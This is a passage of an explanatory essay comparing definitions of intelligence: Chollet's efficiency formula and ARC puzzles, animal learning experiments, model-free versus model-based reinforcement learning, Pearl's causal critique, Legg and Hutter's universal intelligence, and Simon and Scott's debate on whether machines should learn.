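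*P* stands for priors, the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before training. *E* stands for experience, the total information about the solution that is new to the learner at each step of training, divided by the length of the solution. Repeating a lesson adds nothing to *E* once the learner has absorbed it, but if a slow learner needs the lesson a hundred times, all hundred count. *GD* stands for generalisation difficulty, the fraction of the solution that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right. *GD* is zero if the test requires nothing that the training did not.

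Training can go well or badly, so in the full formula Chollet weights the fraction by the probability of each possible course of training, and courses that never reach *θ* add nothing to the total.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game until each wins 90% of its games, so *θ* is 0.9, and let *ω* be 1 and *GD* be 0.5 for both. One program needs ten practice games and the other needs ten thousand. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and both programs seem to contain 100 bits of it at the start, so *P* is 0.1. The first program gets the other 900 bits from its ten games, so its *E* is 0.9. The second learns very little from each game, so much of the same information is still new to it in the next one. If this adds up to 90,000 bits, its *E* is 90.

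Someone then inspects the code of the ten-game program and finds that its programmer wrote 999 of the 1,000 bits into it. The last row of the table gives the program's corrected score.

| Program | *GD* | *P* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand games | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 | 0.005 |
| Ten games, as it first seemed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Ten games, with the strategy built in | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

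Before the inspection, the ten-game program seemed 90 times as intelligent as its rival. Afterwards it gets less than a fifth of its rival's score. Because *P* + *E* is 1 in both rows, the whole penalty comes from *GD* rather than from the larger *P*. *GD* cannot be larger than the part of the solution that the system lacked at the start.

### Whether anyone can measure it

The lengths in the formula depend on the programming language. Chollet notes that changing the language changes a length by at most a constant. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, replies that adding a constant to the top and bottom of a fraction can change it greatly. Suppose 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is missing, so that *GD* is 1/100. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, *GD* becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task has gone from nearly trivial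 to nearly as hard as possible.

Researchers could agree on a more sensible language, but their choice would still affect which tasks look simple, since a language with a short command for playing chess makes chess look simple. Gurevich's more serious objection is that no program can compute these lengths in general, or even guarantee an estimate within a fixed distance of them. Chollet hoped that AI researchers would aim for a computable approximation of his formula, but they could not know how good their approximation was. Gurevich likes the idea that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but thinks it doesn't need the mathematics.

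In practice the main difficulty is measuring priors. Chollet admits that quantifying them fully would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and then counting experience. This works for two versions of the same neural network, but it is doubtful for different species. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) apply his definition to chimpanzees, which can acquire sign language but much more slowly than people do. They take this to suggest that chimpanzees are less generally intelligent, at least in this domain. But if human infants are born with a disposition to learn language, some of the difference comes from priors. Nobody knows how many bits that disposition amounts to, so the comparison cannot show how much more efficiently the child learns.

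### The ARC puzzles

Since he could not compute the formula, Chollet made a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, which pair an input grid with the correct output grid. In one puzzle, the input shows a red shape and a blue shape, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver then gets a new input, with the shapes in other places, and has to draw the output. Nobody tells the solver the rule or the size of the output grid. One wrong square makes the answer wrong, and the solver gets three attempts.

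Several features make the puzzles hard to memorise. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one is little help with the next. Chollet kept 200 of them private, because developers who can see a puzzle can solve it themselves and write the solution into their program. Most of the puzzles were made by hand. If a program had generated them all, a developer could have worked out how it did so and produced unlimited practice material, which is how developers can make a program skilled at a video game.

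The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of notions about objects, goals, small numbers and space that infants seem to have very early. Chollet accepts that the exact list is still unsettled. His evidence in 2019 that the puzzles were fair to people was also thin, because it showed only that each puzzle had been solved by at least one person in a group of three with high IQs.

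ARC measures much less than Chollet's formula does. Every solver gets the same few examples and is scored on correct answers, so the score doesn't account for how much the solver learned before the test. AI systems have since solved many of the puzzles, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. That efficiency refers to running cost, though, whereas Chollet's formula counts information.

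### Learning to learn

In 1949, Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, showed that rhesus monkeys can learn more efficiently with experience. A monkey saw two different objects, one of which had food under it, and could move one of them. The food stayed with the same object for several trials while the objects swapped sides at random. Then Harlow brought out a new pair. Thomas (2019) explains in *Learning to learn* that Harlow's apparatus kept the experimenter from giving the animals unintended hints.

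The monkeys could only guess on the first trial with a new pair, so the second trial measures what they learned from the first. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, gives results for 344 such problems. The monkeys were right on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems, hardly better than chance, and on over 90% in the last 112. At the start they had improved gradually over many trials, but by the end one trial was usually enough to learn a new pair.

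The obvious explanation is that the monkeys had learned a rule, which was to choose an object again if it had food under it and otherwise to choose the other one. *Structure learning in action* distinguishes learning the structure that all the problems shared, in which one object always has food under it and its position is irrelevant, from learning which object has the food in a particular problem. Once a monkey knows the structure, it needs only one trial to learn which object has the food.

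Medin doubted that the monkeys needed anything so abstract. He proposed that they came to respond to the reward they expected from each object, and that this expectation carried over from one pair to the next although the objects changed. He did agree that reward did not simply strengthen whatever the monkey had just done. Early in training, monkeys did better on a problem when their first guess was right than when it was wrong, but later they did better when it was wrong. A reward that only strengthened the last choice could not cause this reversal.

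Under either explanation, the monkeys had become more efficient learners, or gained what Woodrow called "the capacity to acquire capacity". If intelligence is efficiency, they had presumably become more intelligent, but the formula may not give them a higher score. By problem 345, a monkey lacks only one bit of information, which object has the food. That makes *P* almost 1 and *GD* almost 0, so the monkey gets a very low score for that problem, like the program with the card strategy built in.

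Chollet partly anticipated this. He distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a fair test should discount, from assumptions about how to learn, which he says "are intelligence". But he concedes that the boundary is not sharp, and what Harlow's monkeys learned seems to be both. The best way to find out what they gained is to test them on different problems. According to Medin, learning to solve problems by sight helped monkeys a little with problems they had to solve by touch. So they had become much better at one kind of problem and perhaps slightly better at others.

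### One kind of puzzle

Psychologists once tried to use Harlow's problems to compare species, and their attempt shows the danger of measuring efficiency with a single kind of task. Thomas recounts that in 1965 J. M. Warren published a graph showing how often each of six species was right on the second trial. A rhesus monkey reached 85% after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached only 60% after 1,800. By 1970 another researcher had extended the graph to 16 species, with a child of IQ 136 at the top and a tree shrew at the bottom.

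Warren himself gave up the idea in 1974. The problems were visual, and monkeys see colour, depth and detail much better than most other mammals, so a poor score might come from poor eyesight. Other experimenters then gave rats problems based on smell. In one study, rats had to find the odd one out among three scented ping-pong balls, and three rats were right on 87% of second trials in problems 16 to 30, compared with 33% for guessing. They had learned to learn in far fewer problems than the rat on Warren's graph, though they had not grasped the idea of oddness, since they were at chance on first trials. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but it does show that the species ranking partly reflected differences in eyesight.

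Chollet recognised that the same worry applies to ARC. He had not shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and he compared his hopes for it with the hope in the 1970s that a machine good at chess would be good at many other things.

He also suggests a broader test. Researchers would train a program on one video game, then measure how much practice it needs to reach a set level in each of several unfamiliar games of the same type. Repeating this with many starting games would average out the peculiarities of any one game. The test would be expensive, and all its tasks would still be games.

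### Whether people are the right yardstick

Chollet wants to measure machines on tasks that matter to people, because he thinks these are the only ones that anyone can assess at present. Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, reject this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. People are good at the things evolution required of them and can't easily see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player of all time, but he is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are not very hard to write play far better.

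Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two claims are compatible, since Hassabis is talking about what a brain could do without those limits.

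Chollet had already conceded most of this. He pointed out that people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He and Goldfeder's group both rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. So they mainly disagree about whether to call human intelligence "general" and whether to use it as the benchmark.

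Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of general AI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills rather than by a checklist of abilities, because the list of possible skills has no end.

Chollet's efficiency depends on how much experience and prior knowledge a system uses, not on how quickly it learns. A program that plays millions of games against itself in an afternoon learns fast but uses an enormous amount of experience. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of self-play and large-scale simulation as ways of surpassing people. Their measure also has no term for priors, so a program with the strategy built in would seem to adapt instantly. An engineer with a good simulator may not care about either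 point. But when experience has to come from the real world, as when an employee learns what particular clients want, a system that needs ten thousand examples may never get them, however quickly it could process them.

The proposal also falls short of some of its own standards. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise rival definitions for being impossible to assess, yet they don't specify what makes a task useful, so nobody can say which tasks to test. Their definition also still uses human performance as the level a machine has to beat.

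### A fast learner that knows nothing

Even if intelligence is how efficiently one learns, an intelligent system must start with some knowledge. Chollet argues from the No Free Lunch theorem that learning from data always requires assumptions, and that people learn so efficiently because of the ones they are born with. For example, endlessly many rules fit the three examples in an ARC puzzle. A solver with no assumptions would have no reason to prefer "the red shape moves until it touches the blue one" to a rule that works for those three grids but gives an absurd answer for the fourth.

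A more realistic case is a system that has good general assumptions but no skills yet. Suppose it could master any trade in a day but has only just been switched on. By Chollet's definition it is already very intelligent, although it cannot do anything useful. That seems acceptable, because people also call children bright before they have learned to do much.

The opposite case is harder for the view. A retired doctor may struggle to learn how to use a new phone yet still recognise illnesses that baffle younger colleagues. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, and they usually count both. Chollet's definition covers only the first. He says he meant it to help people build flexible AI, not to be the one true definition. Leaving out the doctor's knowledge does no harm for that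 purpose, but it is a large omission in a general account of intelligence.

Henry Molaison, who could retain almost no new facts after his brain surgery, raises a different problem. He would have done badly on any measure that depended on acquiring lasting knowledge, but he could probably have solved many ARC puzzles, since each takes only a few minutes and requires no memory of the one before. If so, ARC tests an ability that survives the loss of most lasting learning. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, which many people would call reasoning.

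## The view that intelligence needs reasoning as well as learning

Reasoning means working out something new from what one already knows. A commuter who hears on the radio that her usual bridge has closed can choose another road without first driving up to the barrier. Some philosophers and scientists think this ability is what makes a creature intelligent. They would not call a creature intelligent if it could only repeat what had worked before, however well it had learned to do so.

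### Drill and training

The best-known argument that habits are not intelligent comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle wrote that a good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks perfectly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. For Ryle, intelligent performers also apply the standards they meet, by noticing and correcting their mistakes and building on what worked.

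Ryle's example was walking. Adults walk along a pavement without thinking about their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each foothold and keeps any new trick that helps. A habit produces the same performance each time, whereas the mountaineer adjusts each step in the light of earlier ones and so, in Ryle's phrase, "is still learning". Drill produces habits, as when a recruit practises sloping arms until he can do it in his sleep. Map-reading always requires thought, so an instructor has to teach it with examples and criticism until the recruit can judge for himself.

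Taken literally, Ryle's description of intelligent practice is too broad, because it also covers MENACE, Michie's matchbox machine, which adjusts its play in the light of earlier games. His example of a soldier who hits the bull's-eye gives a better test. We can find out whether the shot was luck or skill by looking at what else the soldier can do. A marksman will still hit near the centre when the wind picks up or the target moves, and he can tell the soldier beside him what to allow for. If Michie had changed the rules so that three in a row lost the game, MENACE would have kept making rows of three until enough defeats had removed the beads for those moves, but a child would have changed tactics as soon as someone explained the new rule.

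Ryle would not have agreed that reasoning makes the difference, at least if the reasoning has to come before the act. Much of the same chapter attacks what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person plans it first. Witty people make good jokes without being able to state a recipe for them. Planning can also be intelligent or stupid, so if every intelligent act required intelligent planning, that planning would require intelligent planning of its own, and nobody could ever begin. This is a good argument against the claim that reasoning precedes every intelligent act, but it does not refute the weaker claim that an intelligent creature must be able to work out what to do when its habits fail.

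### Testing an action in thought

Ryle's former student Daniel Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, described what such a creature would need. He sorted creatures by how they come to act well. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones whose behaviour is bad. Skinnerian creatures try various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, as the pigeon in Skinner's box did. This works unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures try out actions in thought and discard the stupid ones before acting. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses "die in our stead".

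Dennett added Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, which also think with tools and words that others have made. A pair of scissors gives its user some of the intelligence that went into designing it. The Arctic seal hunter who learned from his elders would be a Gregorian creature.

Testing an action in thought is useful only if the actions that do well in the test usually do well in the world. So a Popperian creature must have a lot of information about its surroundings, in what Dennett called an inner environment. This must let the creature judge actions correctly, but it need not be a copy of the world. For example, a creature can judge that touching a hot stove would burn it without anything in its head being hot.

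Dennett uses the beaver as a contrasting example. Beavers hate the sound of running water and try to stop it, which on a river usually mends a leak in their dam. When a researcher played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This mostly inborn routine, like the drill a recruit learns, is useful only while circumstances stay the same. Supporters of the reasoning view therefore care less about whether a behaviour is learned or innate than about whether the creature can adapt it.

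Dennett called his scheme outrageously oversimplified. The same animal can act like a Skinnerian creature at one time and a Popperian one at another, and experiments on rats have shown what determines which way it acts.

### A maze with spoiled cheese

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a more exact version of Dennett's contrast. A model-free learner stores how good each action has been, while a model-based learner stores a model of how the world works, something like a map, and uses it to work out what to do.

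The simplest model-free rule is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* gives the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning as an early and influential example of such a rule. The rule has the same form as the correction to the one-weight network, whose weight also changed in proportion to the error. Kool et al. (2018) describe model-free learning as roughly the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward.

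Suppose a hungry rat explores a T-shaped maze that has cheese in the left arm and grain in the right. Cheese is worth 10 to the rat and grain 6. The learning rate is 0.1, and the learned value of each turn starts at 0. After one visit to the left arm, the value of turning left is 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1, and after a second it is 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 1.9. After about fifty visits to each arm, the values are very close to 10 and 6, so the rat turns left.

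The experimenter then takes the rat out of the maze, feeds it cheese in its home cage and makes it ill, so that cheese is now worth nothing to it. If the rat is a model-free learner, it will still turn left, because it has stored the number 10 for turning left but not the fact that the 10 came from cheese. It will have to turn left and find the worthless cheese five times, while the value falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and finally 5.9, before it prefers the grain.

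A model-based rat learns from the same visits that turning left leads to cheese and turning right leads to grain, and it separately records the value of each food. If cheese loses its value, the rat no longer values turning left.

| Learner | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, before the illness | 10 | 6 | Left |
| Model-free, after the illness | 10 | 6 | Left |
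| Model-based, after the illness | 0 | 6 | Right |

When an action can have different results, a model-based learner multiplies the current value of each result by its probability and adds the products. If the left arm had cheese, worth 10, on nine visits out of ten and grain, worth 6, on the tenth, turning left would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 before the illness. After the illness, when the cheese is worth 0, it would be worth 0.6.

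This calculation takes much more work when there are many steps. A maze with ten junctions and two choices at each has 1,024 routes, and Daw points out in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that a brain could not devote even one neuron to each possible position in chess. A model-free learner only has to compare two stored numbers at each junction. It makes sense for an animal to have both methods, and Dolan and Dayan (2013) review evidence in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that rats and people do.

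### Rats that knew the way

In 1930 the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group first found food on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, by day 12 these rats were doing as well as those that had always found food. Ormrod (2008) adds that they went on to do better.

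The simple value rule does not predict this. Ten days without a reward would leave every value at zero, so the rats should have started on day 11 about where the fed group started on day 1. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout all along and used that knowledge once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman later called what the rats had acquired a cognitive map.

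The latent learning experiment is less conclusive than it sounds. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, criticises the textbooks for presenting such experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reward. Ormrod notes that even the rats given no food in the maze improved somewhat. Being let out of the maze may be a small reward, so they may have been forming the right habits slowly, and the food may only have given them a reason to hurry. What the rats do during the unrewarded days also matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites work by Karn and Munn in which the type of early exposure greatly affected how well rats learned later.

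In an intermediate method, a learner could store, for each place, the other places it usually goes on to visit. When food appeared somewhere, it could combine the food's location with these stored lists and head there at once, without planning the route. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* examines such learners on versions of Tolman's tasks. The simplest form of the method can handle latent learning but not a newly blocked path, which makes the stored lists out of date. Tolman argued that his rats could find detours and shortcuts, which is better evidence for a map than latent learning is.

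In the clearest test, done at Cambridge, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then taught half the rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the other half to dislike the free food. Experiments of this kind usually do this by following the food with an injection that causes sickness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever with no food available.

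The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. No food came while they pressed, so the rats could not have found out by tasting it that pressing had become pointless. They had learned separately that the lever brought a certain food and that the food was bad, and they put the two together.

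Whether this counts as reasoning is debatable. Daw describes it as a simple search through two associations, and Shupe (2024) recounts similar doubts about reports of insight in apes and birds in *The irreconcilability of insight*. But even if the rats have only associations, they use them in a way that a learner with only stored values cannot.

Dolan and Dayan report that rats given much longer training tend to go on pressing for food they no longer want. Similarly, when researchers trained volunteers to work for food and then made that food undesirable, those with little training took account of the change, while those with extensive training did not. This is one of the best pieces of evidence for the reasoning view, because more experience made the behaviour more fluent but less sensible.

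Daw and colleagues devised a gambling game that separates the two methods in people more clearly. A player picks one of two options. Each usually leads to its own room but occasionally to the other option's room, and the player may then win money in whichever room they reach. Suppose a player picks option A, lands in B's usual room, and wins. A model-free learner would pick A again, since it led to a win. A model-based learner would switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to that room. A mixture of both methods best explained people's choices, with large differences between individuals. When players had to do another demanding task at the same time, they relied much more on the model-free method.

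### Machines and causes

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman later made the same argument against neural networks. Their paper *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) argued that networks of the time recognised patterns but did not build models that explain their input.

One of Lake and colleagues' main examples was *Frostbite*, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature drops too far. A model-free network made by DeepMind practised the game for about 924 hours and a human professional for two, but the network got less than a tenth of the professional's score. Lake and colleagues also imagined giving a player new goals, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible. A person can switch at once, but the network would have to train again, as in the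 spoiled cheese example, because the values it had learned were all for the usual score.

They suggested that machines should start with something like the core knowledge that the ARC puzzles assume, and should learn by building causal models from reusable parts. Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had already built a program that learned an unfamiliar written character from a single example by working out which pen strokes could have made it. When it had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else, it was wrong 3.3% of the time, while people were wrong 4.5% of the time. Its makers had built in the idea that characters are made of strokes, so the program did not have to learn everything from examples.

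Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning about probability and causes, went further. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". In November 2026, *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still presented the remark as a summary of the main division in AI.

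Pearl distinguishes questions about what we see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a barometer reads low on 30% of days, and it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. If you see a low reading, the chance of rain is 80%. If you push the needle down, the reading is no longer evidence about the weather, and the chance of rain is the overall chance, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. You can't tell from the records alone which figure applies, since they would look the same if needles caused rain. You also need some knowledge of what causes what. You need it too to work out whether it would have rained yesterday if the needle had been stuck.

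Pearl concluded that a system trained only on observations could not answer questions about the effects of actions or about what would have happened otherwise, so it lacked something essential to intelligence. The argument is weaker against a learner that acts. Skinner's pigeon learned what pecking did by pecking, though it had this kind of evidence only for actions it had tried.

Lake's and Pearl's descriptions of neural networks are now out of date. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark on at least half of 26 Atari games after two hours of practice on each. People can give a language model a new goal in one sentence. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 was 97% accurate at identifying which of two related things, such as altitude and temperature, caused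 the other.

Pearl gave a plausible explanation in a 2023 interview with the magazine Amstat News. Language models learn from text by people who already understand causes, so they can get causal information without inferring it from raw observations. But most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by being told, and nobody denies that they know it. In 2026 AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, which they could not have done just by repeating what the text contains. Pearl may still be right that intelligence requires a model of causes, but "no intelligence" is no longer a reasonable description of these systems.

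### Whether the reasoning is itself learned

Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn can reasonably reply that the model-based rat had to learn its map, including that there was cheese on the left. According to Daw, learning the map is fairly easy, since a learner only has to keep track of what immediately follows each action. Using the map to choose is harder, so what matters is whether a system can learn to do that too.

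Engineers have built planning into some learning programs. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own models of chess, Go and other games without being given the rules to look ahead with, but people wrote the procedure that searched through possible moves. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network with no built-in search. They used a model-free method on many rounds of a task like Daw's gambling game, then froze the network's weights. Although nobody had programmed it to plan, the frozen network behaved like a model-based learner, switching options after a win that came by the rare route.

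That result may not show reasoning, because enough practice can produce behaviour that looks like it. A rat that had been through fifty rounds of spoiled food might simply store a separate value for turning left when cheese has recently made it ill. To test for reasoning, an experimenter needs a change of a kind the learner has not met before. Large language models are a stronger example of learned reasoning. After training with rewards for correct answers, they increasingly break a problem into steps, check the steps and try something else when one fails, including on problems that are new to them. This supports Colvin's 1921 claim that logical thinking is a habit people acquire.

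As Chollet argued, a learner has to start with some assumptions, so learning cannot account for everything. But the unlearned part may be little more than a rule for adjusting weights, so the reply that reasoning can come from learning is largely right. The dispute is mostly over what a system has learned.

The reasoning view still has an important point. The two rats in the maze had the same experience, learned from it at the same rate and behaved identically until the cheese was spoiled, so their speed in mastering the maze could not have shown which one would cope. Chollet's formula could tell them apart only if the test went beyond the training, as the reasoning view requires.

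Deep Blue is a harder case for this view. It used the rules of chess, which its engineers had given it, to examine moves before making them, so it was a model-based planner and had the ability Skinnerian creatures lack. Someone who thinks intelligence needs both learning and reasoning must agree with Chollet that Deep Blue had no intelligence, because its model came from people. But if what matters is working out what to do, it is hard to see why the origin of the model should make a difference.

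## The view that intelligence is competence, however it was acquired

If it doesn't matter that Deep Blue got its model of chess from engineers, perhaps the origin of an ability never matters. *Learning: The Construction of A Posteriori Knowledge Structures* (Paul Scott, 1983) describes two meanings of "intelligence" that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb separated in the 1940s. Intelligence A is the ability to acquire intelligent performance, and intelligence B is the performance itself. The retired doctor who can't master a new phone but still recognises rare illnesses has little A but plenty of B. Supporters of the competence view think that "intelligence" should mean B. On this view, learning is one way of becoming intelligent, alongside evolution and programming, but it isn't part of intelligence itself.

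Suppose that a program solves a hard physics problem on Monday, and overnight its developers freeze its weights so that it can no longer learn. On Tuesday it solves the problem again in the same way. If intelligence requires being able to learn, the program stopped being intelligent overnight without getting any worse at physics. A defender of the learning view can correctly answer that the program lost whatever abilities it would have gained on Wednesday, but that is a loss of future competence.

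Suppose the developers copy the frozen program onto a second computer. The copy has had no experience. If a system's abilities must come from its own learning, the original is intelligent and the copy isn't, although nobody could tell them apart.

### A score for every agent

The best-known attempt to define intelligence by competence is a formula from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what the definitions in their collection had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

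Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

The agent, *π*, is a rule that takes all the agent's past observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, *μ*, is a rule of the same kind that produces the next observation and reward. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *E* contains every environment whose rule a computer could carry out and in which *V* never exceeds 1, so that no environment can outweigh the others.

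*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same measure of complexity that Chollet later used. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

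They illustrate the framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, each correct guess earns 1/1,000, and the shortest program takes 10 bits for the fair game and 12 for the biased one. The fair game then has four times the weight of the biased one. The table compares two players who never change their guess with one who starts by guessing one, counts the heads, and needs about 20 rounds to notice a bias.

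| Player | Fair coins | Biased coins | 4 × fair + biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2.18 |
| Always guesses two | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Counts heads and adjusts | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.80 |

The formula has no term for learning. A player who always guesses "one" gets a respectable score, and with fair coins does as well as the player who counts. But nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and a guess that suits one game is wrong for another. The only way to do well in both is for the agent to base its actions on what has happened so far, which usually means learning.

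Planning helps for the same reason. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward, but sliding down afterwards earns about sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom. Legg and Hutter therefore treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and learning, without requiring any particular one.

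Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, with a very simple learner. The learner records what reward followed each action in each situation, takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It is roughly MENACE, Michie's matchbox machine, but not limited to noughts and crosses. Although Legg and Hutter define intelligence without mentioning learning, they rank this learner above Deep Blue, which does well only at chess and would miss even trivial patterns anywhere else.

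Legg and Hutter put more weight on learning in their discussion than in their formula. They write that someone who can solve a hard problem at once is showing experience, not intelligence, and that intelligence seems to lie in adapting and learning as fast as the problem allows. But an agent gets full credit for rewards it earns using knowledge its makers built in, because the formula has no equivalent of Chollet's deduction for priors. Such an agent would still have to work out which environment it was in. A frozen language model does something similar when it picks up a pattern from the examples in its input.

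As with Chollet's formula, no program can compute these scores in general, and they depend on the choice of programming language. Adding 20 bits to the length of an environment's shortest description divides its weight by about a million, so the choice could matter more than Legg and Hutter expect. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would have a large weight and Deep Blue would score well. Ranking the simple learner above Deep Blue is sensible, but the ranking depends on an intuition about which environments are simple as well as on the mathematics.

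### Why should machines learn?

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and a Nobel laureate in economics, made the case against learning machines in a chapter called "Why Should Machines Learn?". It appeared in *Machine Learning* (Michalski, Carbonell and Mitchell, 1983), a collection whose description calls the ability to learn one of the most fundamental attributes of intelligent behaviour.

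According to Scott, Simon argued that human learning is slow and wasteful. A medical student takes years to acquire what a teacher knows, and the next student has to start again. With computers, a single copying operation can transfer all of a program's knowledge to another machine. So there seemed little point in making machines learn as humans do when engineers could program the knowledge in directly.

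Scott replied that "just programming" might be harder than learning. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules. In 1983, building one took at least a specialist and a programmer, and the specialist often could not state what he knew. A chess grandmaster can't write down a procedure that would reproduce his play. Students get round this by practising on small problems and forming their own concepts, so even a poor teacher usually gets a good deal across. Scott wrote that if people could state their expertise, programming a machine to write programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course. He also thought that copying complements learning rather than replacing it, because only learning creates new knowledge to copy. Simon had accepted that learning would be necessary in a system too complex for anyone to modify by hand.

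Simon and Scott were each right about something. Nobody could have written down what a large language model knows, so developers had to train it, as Scott expected. They then run huge numbers of copies, as Simon described, and no copy has to repeat the training. But this exchange was about how to build capable machines. Scott said that when a designer supplies all the knowledge, the intelligence A is in the designer and the intelligence B comes from the program. Someone who holds the competence view can accept all of Scott's reply, because learning can be the only practical way to acquire an ability without being part of its definition.

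Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. If a program sees some Studio Ghibli drawings and makes new ones, it is intelligent with respect to that style to the extent that the chosen judges can't tell its drawings from the originals. Ng imagines a language model that reliably gives correct answers in some field, with its weights frozen and all randomness removed from its output. Ng argues that this model is intelligent in that field even though it cannot learn. For Ng, learning is a change in how well a system produces examples. How efficiently a system learns, which is Chollet's measure of intelligence, is a separate matter, so a system can be highly intelligent and a very poor learner.

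Ng's small calculus program is a cleaner example of competence without learning than his frozen model. The program solves problems by fixed rules and learns nothing in any sense, yet most people could not match it in its narrow field. The frozen model can still use examples in its input, even with the randomness removed.

The drawback is that the definition is very broad. Ng accepts that a species expresses intelligence by producing generation after generation of offspring, and that a company does so by continuing to bring out products under one brand. By the same reasoning, a photocopier would qualify, since it takes one example of a page and produces another. The definition excludes it only if the judges insist on something new, and then what counts as intelligent depends largely on who the judges are.

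### General intelligence without quick learning

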